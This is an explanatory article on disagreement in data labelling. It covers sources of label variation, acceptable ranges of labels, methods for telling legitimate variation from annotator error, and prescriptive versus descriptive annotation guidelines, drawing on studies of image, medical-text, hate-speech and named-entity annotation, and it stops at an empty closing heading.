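# Setting limits on acceptable disagreement in data labelling

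## Why labels differ and what an acceptable range is

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching labels to items of data, such as "spam" to an email, "bird" to a photograph, or a score from 1 to 5 to a chatbot's answer. Developers use labelled examples to train machine-learning models, and later to test them by comparing their output with the labels on examples not used in training. The people who assign labels are called annotators. Some do piecework on online platforms, and others are specialists, students or the researchers themselves. Language models now often do the job too. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational-linguistics conferences, all of which used human judges to assess long machine-written texts. Half also used a model as a judge.

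Annotators usually work from guidelines, which are written instructions, definitions and examples that explain what each label means. Even with guidelines, two annotators will sometimes label the same item differently. Most training and testing methods nevertheless require one label per item, called the gold label, which developers treat as correct. An aggregation rule turns several labels into one. Majority vote picks the label that most annotators chose, and the common rule for scores is to average them.

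Majority vote and averaging both discard information. Suppose five annotators label one picture, and three write "bird", one writes "painting" and one writes "cat". Majority vote returns "bird", and a dataset that keeps only gold labels loses the other two answers. If two annotators score a chatbot's reply 1 and 5, the average is 3, which neither of them gave. Among the papers that Mei and colleagues read, three annotators was the most common arrangement. Only about 30% of the papers described any step for resolving disagreements, most often majority vote (38%), then averaging (24%) and discussion to consensus (17%). Disagreement also can't appear when only one person labels an item. Aroyo and Welty (2015) wrote in *Truth Is a Lie* that it was standard practice at the time for a single annotator to see the vast majority of items, often more than 90%.

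### Three sources of label variation

Label variation is any difference between the labels that annotators give to the same item, whatever its cause. Researchers usually trace it to the item, the task and its guidelines, or the annotator. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023) found all three causes in one set of everyday photographs.

Their data came from an open contest in 2021. Ten participants searched a public collection of about nine million machine-labelled images for pictures they expected image-recognition models to get wrong. They submitted 10,668 distinct pairs of an image and a label, under 23 labels such as "bird", "muffin" and "nurse". A group of 41 annotators in the United States, India and Canada judged whether each label fitted its image, with 19 judgements per pair. A second group of 56, in the United States and India, judged 8,326 of the pairs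 again under a different question. The researchers called a pair clear if at least 66% of the judgements were "yes" or at least 66% were "no", and ambiguous otherwise. They found that 38.5% of the pairs were ambiguous, as were 1,433 of the 2,781 pairs labelled "bird". Ordinary photographs would surely produce less disagreement, since the participants looked for hard ones.

One image showed a festive meal, with the label "Thanksgiving". Most annotators answered that they were unsure. This variation comes from the item, because the picture does not show the date or the occasion, and more care or training would not help annotators identify them from it.

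The task also made a difference. The first group answered whether the label applied to the image, while the second judged whether a machine's verdict on the label was right. The outcome changed for 35.8% of the pairs, but only 15 of the nearly 3,000 changes were from a clear "yes" to a clear "no" or the reverse. The rest moved into or out of the ambiguous category. The whole figure can't be attributed to wording, because the second group consisted of different people, with no Canadians among them, and the researchers had picked many of the pairs because the first group disagreed about them. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", an annotator could label "Berlin" as a location or as an organisation (the German government). Both labels are sensible until the guidelines specify how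 to label a city's name when it stands for a government.

Labels can also vary with the annotator's country. Parrish and colleagues show one picture that 92% of the American annotators accepted as a "bird" while 86% of the Indian annotators were unsure. Few people from either country saw any single image, so one image is weak evidence. Country explains only part of the variation. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement in the first group was 0.57 among the Indian annotators and 0.53 among the Americans, but only 0.38 among the Canadians, below the 0.47 for the group as a whole.

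Other researchers divide the sources of disagreement slightly differently. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, name the annotator, the item and the context. By context they mean the moment of labelling, since the same person may answer the same question differently on another day or make an accidental error. They leave out the task because they assume it is well designed. Xu and Jurgens (2026), who surveyed more than 110 works in *Beyond Consensus*, keep the item, task and annotator, and also distinguish systematic from random variation. A lasting difference in how two groups read a kind of text will recur in new data, whereas accidental errors follow no pattern that a model could learn. They also point out that the sources interact. A text may be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another, so it is often impossible to attribute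 a disagreement to the item or the task alone.

### From noise to information

For a long time the usual view was that label variation is noise. On this view, every item has one true label, annotators sometimes get it wrong, and their mistakes cancel out if enough of them vote, so high agreement is a sign of good data. This reasoning is sound where a true label exists and the mistakes are independent. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts it for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird. A year later, however, Parrish and colleagues had over a thousand images on which their annotators could not agree whether there was a bird.

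Aroyo and Welty had challenged the older view with evidence from medical text. They asked annotators how each sentence related two highlighted terms. One sentence reported that patients with severe renal failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", both reasonable readings, and experts were no better than lay people at telling when a sentence expresses one and not the other. Another sentence said that DDT was used during the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus because antibiotics were in short supply. Annotators disagreed about whether this sentence expresses the relation that antibiotics treat typhus, since a reader can infer it from the shortage but the sentence doesn't state it. They agreed when a sentence plainly called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. Annotators therefore disagreed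 more when a sentence expressed the relation less clearly, which is why Aroyo and Welty called disagreement "not noise but signal". Their method records how many votes each relation received for each sentence, rather than only the winning relation.

Basile and colleagues extended the argument to testing. If developers score a model against one gold label, the model loses marks for an answer that many annotators also gave. Some researchers had proposed cleaning up the data or testing models only on items where annotators agree. Basile and colleagues replied that this discards information and is unnecessary, because methods for scoring a model against the full spread of labels already exist. Plank then suggested the name "human label variation" for plausible differences, arguing that "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. The term excludes mistakes such as slips of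 attention, which label variation in the broad sense includes.

This work led to perspectivism, whose supporters keep annotators' differing labels as information instead of removing them. Khurana and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which only the annotation includes several views, from a strong form, in which the model's output reflects them too. Practice has changed less than theory. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and describes majority vote as still the standard way to settle disagreement. It also describes a shift from people producing labels to people checking labels that a model has proposed. This shift probably hides some variation before any vote, since annotators tend to confirm plausible suggestions.

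Perspectivists accept that some labels are not worth keeping. Aroyo and Welty flag an annotator as low quality if that person consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other annotator. Before doing this, they set aside the least clear sentences so that annotators are not penalised for receiving a batch with many of them. Plank lists separating errors from signal as an important open challenge. A project therefore needs a way to decide which variation to keep.

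Counting votes is not enough to decide which labels are acceptable, as the five annotators from earlier show. Majority vote drops both "painting" and "cat". Keeping every label as a distribution of 60% "bird", 20% "painting" and 20% "cat" preserves both. Each minority label came from one person, so the counts are identical, but if the picture is a painting of a bird, "painting" is a fair description and "cat" is wrong.

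### The acceptable range

The painting example comes from Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024). *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* notes that "painting" and "bird" would both be reasonable labels for such an image, and "cat" would not. An item's acceptable range is the set of labels that a given task counts as good enough for it, and the edges of that range are the limits, or bounds, of acceptable disagreement. In symbols, if *L* is the set of all labels on offer, the acceptable range of item *x* in task *t* is a subset *A*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) of *L*. Here *L* is {painting, bird, cat} and the range is {painting, bird}. The range has a single member when a task allows one gold label per item, and is the whole of *L* when a task accepts whatever annotators answer.

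The idea of a range is older than the passage. Aroyo and Welty wrote of a "range of reasonable interpretations", and Plank mentions work from 2018 on a range of acceptable annotations. Fleisig and colleagues treat the limits of the range as a choice somebody has to make, and they make three claims about it.

Fleisig and colleagues hold that the limits on acceptable disagreement depend on the task. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), for example, annotators had to say whether a photo contained a bird "or a depiction of a bird". The instructions listed toys, cartoons and paintings as depictions, so the correct answer for a painted bird was "yes". Another question on the same form helped the researchers select unambiguous images. For that set they rejected depictions, as well as birds that were partly hidden or cut off by the frame, but they counted photorealistic renderings as real.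 A painted bird was therefore acceptable for the first question but not for the second. Fleisig and colleagues connect this to the distinction between prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one view set out in the guidelines, and descriptive annotation, in which they give their own. Many tasks mix the two by letting annotators give their own views within limits set by the guidelines.

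They also claim that limits are especially fraught where social norms are involved. An annotator who labels a comment as hate speech is judging what people should or should not say, and cannot point to evidence the way someone ruling out "cat" can point to the picture. Khurana and colleagues give the example "I hate boomers". Readers understand the sentence but disagree about whether boomers are the sort of group that hate speech can target, and so about where the concept ends. Fleisig and colleagues write that researchers disagree about how to turn the concepts of "toxicity" and "alignment" (roughly, how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it) into something an annotator can observe and label.

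Finally, they claim that the limits usually stay implicit. If nobody sets them, aggregation sets them by default, and people will struggle to locate or contest the resulting boundary, even when it is demonstrably unfair. Fleisig and colleagues give no worked example of this last point, so it needs evidence from elsewhere.

### Where the limit lies, who sets it, and whether it is written down

Any limit raises three separate questions that are easy to confuse. The first is where the limit lies, meaning which labels are acceptable and which are not. The second is who sets it, which may be the researchers, a paying client, the annotators or the people whom the finished system will affect. The third is whether anyone has written it down.

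Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For the bird-and-bicycle images, the researchers excluded paintings and wrote down the rule. In the contest data of Parrish and colleagues, the first group of annotators received no special training for the task and chose between "Bird", "Not Bird" and "Unable to tell", so each annotator decided whether art counted. One artistic depiction of a bird was ambiguous according to this group's labels and a clear "bird" according to the second group's. Parrish and colleagues did set and publish a 66% threshold, but it only converts the annotators' individual decisions into an overall result and doesn't specify whether paintings count. Similarly, Aroyo and Welty's filter for low-quality annotators uses an explicit rule, but the crowd's answers determine whom it excludes.

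A limit may also be written down for annotators but never published. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers released guidelines for 34.1% of the tasks and reported training for annotators in 18.7%. Mei and colleagues, who counted any information about guidelines, found some in about half of the papers they reviewed. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that a practice may have taken place even if a paper doesn't report it, so some of those annotators may have worked under quite precise limits that people using the labels today can't look up.

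## Telling legitimate variation from error

Annotators will choose labels that the written guidelines did not anticipate, and someone then has to decide whether each one is a reasonable alternative or a mistake. In *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations*, Palomaki, Rhinehart and Tseng (2018) count a label as acceptable if it meets the task's standard of quality. They define quality as how well the result fulfils the requirements of whoever requested the labels. They accept that many tasks are subjective, but they do not always trust the crowd's combined answer.

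### Acceptable labels and popular labels

Their main example reuses the medical sentences that Aroyo and Welty collected. According to one sentence, riboflavin (vitamin B2) deficiency may occur in adolescents and may be related to their dietary intake of riboflavin. Fifteen annotators chose from a list of relations between the highlighted terms, "riboflavin" and "riboflavin deficiency". They could pick more than one, and they gave 16 labels in all.

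| Label | Times chosen | Verdict of Palomaki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| associated with | 4 | acceptable |
| causes | 3 | possibly outside the range |
| symptom | 3 | possibly outside the range |
| side effect | 1 | possibly outside the range |
| prevents | 1 | acceptable |
| manifestation | 1 | unlikely to be right |
| part of; diagnose by test or drug; other | 1 each | none given |

Which labels are acceptable depends on the phrase "dietary intake", because the sentence does not specify whether the adolescents ate enough riboflavin or too little. "Associated with" fits either reading. If the phrase means the recommended amount, riboflavin prevents the deficiency, and the one annotator who chose "prevents" gave an acceptable label. If it means too little, the sentence does suggest a cause, which explains why "causes" and "symptom" were popular. But the cause is a lack of riboflavin,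 not riboflavin itself, so neither label describes the relation between the highlighted terms. A rule that kept every label with at least two votes would therefore keep "causes" and "symptom" and discard "prevents".

Two other examples also show that a label's popularity doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. For a sentence stating that several fungi cause fungal infections, 13 of 15 annotators chose "causes" and only one chose "associated with". The less popular label is also acceptable, since anything that causes an infection is associated with it. In a different dataset, ten people described a recording of an electric kitchen beater. Six wrote "drill" or something close to it, which is wrong, while two wrote "machine", which is vague but correct. Palomaki and colleagues would still keep "drill", because it records what the beater sounds like to most listeners. A developer might want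 that information.

The three researchers made these judgements themselves and did not ask anyone else to repeat the exercise. A different task could also change the verdicts. For example, someone collecting sentences that hint at a causal link might well accept "causes" for the riboflavin sentence.

They suggest that designers who want a fixed set of labels first run a pilot in which annotators can answer freely. The designers then sort the unexpected answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and add the acceptable ones to the scheme as new options. An earlier project on pairs of nouns worked similarly. Annotators first described how the two nouns were related in their own words, and the designers read these paraphrases before settling on a fixed format and longer guidelines. A pilot reveals unexpected labels before the main work begins, but the designers must still judge which ones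 are acceptable.

Palomaki and colleagues also suggest checking annotators with "golden questions", which are simple, objective questions that should get the same answer from everyone and need not concern the task. Many projects instead mix in items that experts have already labelled and compare each annotator's answers with the experts'. Designers often pick tricky items for these checks, and where several labels are acceptable, an annotator can fail with a good answer. An annotator who answers golden questions consistently is probably paying attention, so their unusual answers to harder questions deserve a closer look. But a careful annotator can still misread a sentence, so good answers to golden questions don't show that any particular label is right. Palomaki and colleagues concede that someone must still separate acceptable variation from variation that a badly designed question produces.

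### Asking the same annotator again

An annotator is unlikely to make the same slip of attention twice on one item, so a label repeated some weeks later more likely reflects a settled view. If the label changes, the earlier one may have been a guess. Researchers seldom measure this consistency, which they call intra-annotator agreement or test-retest reliability. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported it, over half of them about machine translation. Very few of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) measured it. They mainly judged quality by agreement between different annotators.

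Abercrombie and colleagues then ran the test themselves on four kinds of task. Annotators judged whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to something. The 50 items for each task had all caused high disagreement among earlier annotators. Sixteen people labelled all the items twice, two weeks apart. On average they repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, ranging from 69.2% for sentiment to 80.5% for reference. The most consistent person did so 81.5% of the time. Two different people gave the same answer 66.7% of the time, so annotators agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with each other on these items. Easier items would presumably produce steadier answers, although an earlier study of hate-speech labels, also led by Abercrombie, found almost the same self-agreement (74.5%).

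The researchers hoped to use the two measures together to find out why annotators disagree. If people disagree with each other but repeat their own answers, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labelling is poor. On this reading, 14.5% of the items reflected different views and 36.5% reflected ambiguity or poor quality. Another 40% were straightforward. On the remaining 9%, annotators agreed with each other but not with their own earlier answers, which might indicate systematic errors or a change in values.

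To check this reading, two postdoctoral researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no significant relation to the measurements. The researchers also disagreed with each other. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.47 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another and 0.02 on the task about reference. The method may have failed, or the researchers may have been unable to recognise what it measures. Nobody has yet shown that repeat labelling can separate a subjective item from an ambiguous one.

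Annotators may also change an answer because they have learned something, and a project that treats every change as carelessness would penalise them for improving. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to label dialogues in which one speaker tries to influence another. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again from scratch. Psychologists and communication experts listed 2.28 possible consequences of giving in per text on the first pass and 3.27 on the second. The teachers, parents and adolescents hardly changed (2.45 and 2.51). Written answers from all the groups tended to become broader and more detailed.

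Changes of this kind do not always bring annotators closer together. In Markiewicz and colleagues' study, agreement between annotators on the influence techniques hardly moved, from 0.319 to 0.327. But in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored the same texts, and their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own old ones. The two may have reached a common understanding of the scale, although comparing only each annotator's old and new scores would make both look unreliable.

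An annotator can also be consistently wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which two annotators each check twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge answers "true" both times, and the other answers "false" both times, so they score equally well on self-agreement. An annotator who misreads the guidelines in the same way every time would score just as well.

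### Asking for reasons

If annotators explain their labels, other people can check the reasoning. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies this to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators with a background in computational linguistics labelled 500 items from a collection where earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give an item several labels and wrote one sentence to justify each, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the unnamed explanations for each item, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

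The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it later approved their own explanation for it. In one example, the text was about some people making little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence there, and the annotators had to assess the statement that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four chose "contradiction", but one also marked the statement as following from the text, explaining that both sentences suggest the speaker does not understand. All four later rejected this explanation, including the annotator who wrote it.

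Annotators approved 88.6% of their own explanations, and at least two of the three colleagues approved 82.8%. Of the 878 distinct labels across the 500 items, 129 (15%) were errors by the researchers' definition. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed explanations that their own writers had rejected, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that colleagues approved. Items still had 1.5 labels on average after the self-check, down from about 1.8, so most of the variation consisted of labels whose explanations an annotator had written and later approved.

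Annotators can disagree about whether a label is valid, even when one of them chose it. In one example, annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and had to label the statement that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gives a price in cents. That annotator later rejected this explanation, presumably because the text gives only the lowest price, but two of the three other annotators accepted it. The label is an error if the annotator who chose it decides, and acceptable if the others do. Weber-Genzel and colleagues let the annotator who chose the label decide, and describe this as a strict definition.

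They also tested whether the errors could be found without consulting the writers. They ranked labels by the number of approvals from colleagues and looked at the 100 with the fewest. Of these, 47 were errors, compared with about 15 expected from random selection, but that was only about a third of all the errors. Ranking by votes that earlier researchers had collected from 100 crowd workers on the same items found 35, which is more evidence that popularity is a poor guide. However, counting how many of the four trained annotators had chosen each label found 42, so the annotators' training may have helped more than the written reasons. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, found 46 after reading the explanations. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models for more of the procedure, both to write the explanations and to judge them.

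Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that the four annotators differed a great deal in how readily they rejected their own labels, while the particular item made almost no difference. Whether a label became an "error" therefore depended heavily on who had written it. Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items (the odds were about a third lower), even though those labels departed from the consensus much more often. When a text allows several readings, people can usually still make sense of the one they chose.

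Approval from other annotators has a similar weakness. Some pairs of annotators approved each other's explanations more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues point out that these pairs may share an interpretation, but they may also share a bad habit, such as assuming that a statement follows because it repeats words from the text, or have learned from the same training examples. If all four annotators have the same bad habit, they will all approve the mistake. Annotators also read everyone else's reasons before judging their own, so some may have withdrawn a reasonable label because another annotator's explanation sounded better.

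### Letting annotators classify their disagreements

A verdict of "approved" or "rejected" does not explain why two people differed. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, asked annotators to work this out for themselves. Their dataset consists of Reddit comments in six languages, each with a series of questions about what the comment implies, such as whom it concerns and whether it attributes something good or bad to them. Annotators sorted each disagreement into one of five categories:

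- **error**: at least one annotator made a mistake
- **orthogonal**: the answers differ but are all correct at the same time
- **conditional**: the disagreement merely follows from a different answer to an earlier question
- **subjective**: the annotators read the comment differently, and each accepts that the other readings are valid
- **disjunct**: none of the other categories fits, usually because one annotator rejects another's reading

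Annotators can give different answers that don't conflict. For example, a comment about the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey implied both that Muslim Turks had suffered harm and that President Erdogan had behaved badly. The form asked for the main implication, and the annotators picked different ones but did not dispute each other's choices.

The annotators first reviewed their answers alongside everyone else's, corrected their mistakes and proposed a category for each disagreement. They settled differences over the categories by majority vote and discussion. Finally, they compared short sentences that summarised each person's full set of answers, because answers were often hard to interpret in isolation.

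The results varied considerably between questions about the same comments. Annotators initially agreed on 55% of the comments when asked whether the implied claim was positive, negative or neutral, and error alone explained the disagreement on another 21%. The disagreement was purely subjective on 4% of the comments, disjunct on 9%, purely orthogonal on none and mixed on the rest. When asked what time the claim referred to, annotators initially agreed on only 34% of the comments, but error alone explained the disagreement on just 4%. The disagreement was orthogonal on another 34%, subjective on 19% and disjunct on 4%. These figures leave out conditional disagreements. Across all the questions, initial agreement, corrected errors and orthogonal answers together covered at least 72% of the comments.

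Schouten and colleagues conclude that their data are of high quality, but their evidence is narrow. They analysed 47 of the 499 English comments, and only ones where the annotators already agreed on whether the comment was potentially toxic and whether it implied anything toxic. This excluded disputes about toxicity itself, where groups of annotators often differ systematically. The annotators also judged their own disagreements. Three colleagues discussing their answers may well prefer to call a difference "subjective", because calling it "error" requires someone to admit a mistake. If all three misunderstood a comment in the same way, there would be no disagreement to classify.

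### How much of the variation is error

Some apparent disagreement comes from missing labels rather than competing ones. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied emotion labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One of the three annotators had labelled only 184 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, this person's agreement with a colleague was 0.08 over the whole book, but 0.39 over those 184 passages. The other two annotators also agreed more on these passages, so the passages were probably easier, and the blanks do not account for the whole increase. Still, counting blanks as judgements that no emotion was present would greatly overstate the disagreement.

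Researchers have also classified disagreements in two established language tasks. In named-entity labelling, annotators mark each name and its type, such as person, location or organisation. In discourse-relation labelling, they decide how one sentence relates to the next when no word such as "because" makes the relation explicit. The table gives the percentage of disagreements that the researchers attributed to each source.

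| Task and data | Error | Ambiguous text | Guidelines or task design | Demanding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, English (200 disagreements) | 10.5 | 9.5 | 80 | not used |
| Names, Danish (118) | 41.5 | 6 | 52.5 | not used |
| Names, Bavarian (64) | 67.2 | 15.6 | 17.2 | not used |
| Discourse relations, English (about 195) | 17 | 48 | 12 | 23 |

The discourse figures come from *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, in which Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) examined 100 pairs of sentences labelled by the same three crowd workers. Of the 300 labels, 35% matched at least one other worker's, and the table covers the rest. In one pair, a man lowers a window in the first sentence, and in the second it is raining heavily and he shows his annoyance at having no umbrella. One worker read this as "he opened it although it was raining" and another as two things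 happening at once. Yung and colleagues accepted both readings. They counted a label as an error when they could think of no justification for it. For example, one worker marked two sentences as equivalent although one was about a friendship and the other about somebody's mother.

This standard differs from the one in VariErr because nobody asked the workers what they had in mind. Yung and colleagues also noticed that some workers chose "no relation" whenever a pair was difficult. One of these workers gave that label to the sentences about the friendship and the mother, where it is appropriate, but perhaps only out of habit. A reviewer who looked at that label alone would have no reason to question it. The researchers suspect that there may be no clear boundary between error and legitimate variation in such an ambiguous task.

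Error can cause only a minority of disagreements in newer kinds of data too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases resulted purely from error.

The figures for names come from Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Different Tastes of Entities*. For English, they compared a well-known dataset from 2003 with a corrected version from 2023. The correctors had also changed the rules, for instance by labelling national sports teams as organisations instead of locations, and such changes produced 80% of the disagreements. The Danish comparison also used two published versions. Many of the Danish errors concerned hyphenated pairs of sports clubs, and Peng and colleagues had simplified the labels to compare the languages,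 which may have inflated the error figure. The Bavarian labels came from two annotators who had worked separately, and nobody had reconciled their answers. Error accounted for two-thirds of the disagreements in this case, which is the more common situation. A low error rate in a dataset that experts have revised for twenty years therefore does not show what the error rate will be in a new one.

One linguist per language decided what had caused each disagreement. A second person classified 50 of the English cases, and their agreement with the linguist was 0.62. The two had the most trouble deciding whether the text lacked information or the annotator lacked knowledge. For example, an annotator who has never heard of Feucht, a small town in Bavaria, may mislabel its name. Peng and colleagues count this as an error because a search would have shown what Feucht was.

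Many of the Bavarian errors counted as errors only under the Bavarian guidelines. When a sentence describes someone going to Edeka, a supermarket chain, one annotator may label Edeka a location and another an organisation. Peng and colleagues classified this disagreement as an annotator's error, but they note that in the English data they would have attributed it to a change in the guidelines, since different versions of the English guidelines support different labels. An assessor who accepted any version of the English guidelines would have found fewer errors in the same Bavarian labels.

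## How guidelines permit or forbid variation

The guidelines determined whether a Bavarian annotator's label for Edeka counted as an error. Designers can write guidelines that leave annotators almost no choice, or they can ask annotators only for their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named these approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing) and ran an experiment to compare them.

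### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Prescriptive annotation suits a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy. If two annotators label a post differently, either one of them has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the designers can find out which. Outsiders can also read and object to the policy, but only if the company publishes it. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines that reached the press in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them.

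Descriptive annotation works like an opinion survey. In one study that Röttger and colleagues cite, people in eight countries differed greatly over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but all regarded support for mass murder as very harmful. Imposing a single definition of harm would have hidden this pattern. But a representative spread of views on each item takes dozens or hundreds of annotators, and one project that recruited 641 people collected their labels for only 15 texts. Designers also struggle to tell a sincere minority view from a mistake, since no answer is defined as correct.

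Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general. They advise designers to choose one openly, because a dataset built without this choice will neither represent people's views properly nor apply one view consistently. Other researchers have since extended the distinction to the data used to align chatbots.

### An experiment with 60 annotators

Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 annotators in the United Kingdom through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group worked from a different prompt.

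| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion and ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Set your own feelings aside and apply the linked criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
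| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much several annotators agree beyond chance. Annotators in the personal-judgement group agreed 73.9% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.20, which implies that they would have agreed about two-thirds of the time by chance. They must therefore have used one of the two labels much more often than the other.

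The posts came from an older collection in which three annotators had labelled most items. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts that had split those annotators two to one, so agreement on ordinary posts would presumably be higher. It is therefore more striking that the detailed guidelines produced high agreement.

A short definition didn't help. The people who received one disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave their personal opinion, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) had found something similar in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* when they showed a definition of hate speech to one of two groups of internet users. People's opinions moved partly towards the definition, but agreement stayed very low. In the later experiment, however, the published prompt for the short-definition group omits the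 request to set personal feelings aside, so the detailed criteria may not account for the whole gap between 0.15 and 0.78.

The experiment shows that detailed rules can make people agree, but it doesn't show that the rules are right. Röttger and colleagues did not compare the labels with any independent standard, and an equally detailed but narrower or broader definition of hate speech might have produced the same kappa. (They also treat hate speech as subjective, which other researchers dispute.) Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by type of violence. The researchers focused on high agreement and achieved it, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

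### Most tasks mix the two

Röttger and colleagues also placed 11 existing datasets on hate speech and other abuse on a scale from descriptive to prescriptive, based on what their creators had published. They judged three to be very descriptive and two very prescriptive. Four leaned one way or the other, and two did not clearly fit either approach. One of those two, from 2016, has 11 fine-grained criteria for hate speech, which looks prescriptive. But one criterion is whether a tweet uses a "problematic" hashtag, and each annotator has to decide which hashtags are problematic.

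Röttger and colleagues regard such mixtures as a fault. That seems right when the mixture is accidental, but a designer can mix the approaches on purpose. For example, a designer using the short two-part definition from their experiment could list the protected groups and still let annotators judge for themselves whether a post is abusive. Annotators could then acceptably disagree about abuse, but disagreement about the groups would be an error. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) supports such choices with a modular definition, which designers adapt to the task after establishing what the labels are for.

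### How a guideline fixes some decisions

Guidelines usually begin with a **definition**. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) describe guidelines for finding sentences in business documents that help to justify a purchase by expressing a benefit, advantage or requirement. The definition excludes plain technical description, but experts still read "We are deploying more police officers in the city" in three ways. One took it as a safety measure, another took it as an improvement in citizens' well-being, and a third reasoned that a safer city attracts tourists and revenue.

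Even a term that seems obvious may need defining. Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, observed a team that checked articles on the history of philosophy for "wide-scope" claims, roughly those covering several decades, periods or movements. The team had not defined the term beforehand, and its members understood it differently. Their kappa was about 0.45 on questions about these claims, against 0.71 for the whole task.

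**Criteria** break the definition into smaller questions. Rair and colleagues' experts wrote nine yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence mentions financial gain, cost reduction or a measurable return. They added a rule that the answer is "yes" only if the sentence states the benefit explicitly. A sentence about a platform with automated workflows and configurable dashboards therefore gets a "no" for efficiency, although a reader might well infer that the platform saves time. A sentence stating that automation cuts processing time by 30% gets a "yes" for efficiency but a "no" for financial gain. The rule also stops annotators from reading tourist revenue into the sentence about police officers. However, annotators could still disagree about whether more police officers are a security measure, which is the subject of another of the nine questions.

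**Boundary examples** show annotators where a criterion stops. In the same guidelines, a procedure "required to comply with GDPR", the European data-protection law, counts as regulatory compliance, but it counts as a mandatory requirement only if the sentence also mentions avoiding danger or sanctions, or guaranteeing minimum protection. Without the example, most annotators would probably say "yes" to both. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a format in which each label has an explanation, typical examples, non-examples, and near-hits and near-misses for borderline cases.

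With an **"unsure" option**, annotators don't have to guess. Oortwijn and colleagues recommend an "ambiguous" score and want annotators to state what is unclear, such as a word with two meanings, because the score alone could hide problems with the guidelines. Their main example doesn't quite follow this advice. Annotators scored how much evidence each paragraph by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave about his view of knowledge, and a 0 could mean either mild evidence or that the annotator was unsure.

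Finally, a guideline needs a **rule for unforeseen cases**. It can be a default, like the rule that an unstated benefit always gets a "no", or a procedure for adding new rules. The annotators of Quine's work found paragraphs in which he only reports other philosophers' views, and after discussing them added a rule that such passages provide no evidence of Quine's own view. Adding a rule midway can make earlier labels obsolete, even unanimous ones, because annotators may have agreed under an interpretation that the project has since dropped. Oortwijn and colleagues therefore advise repeating the individual labelling after any drastic change.

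### Finding the gaps

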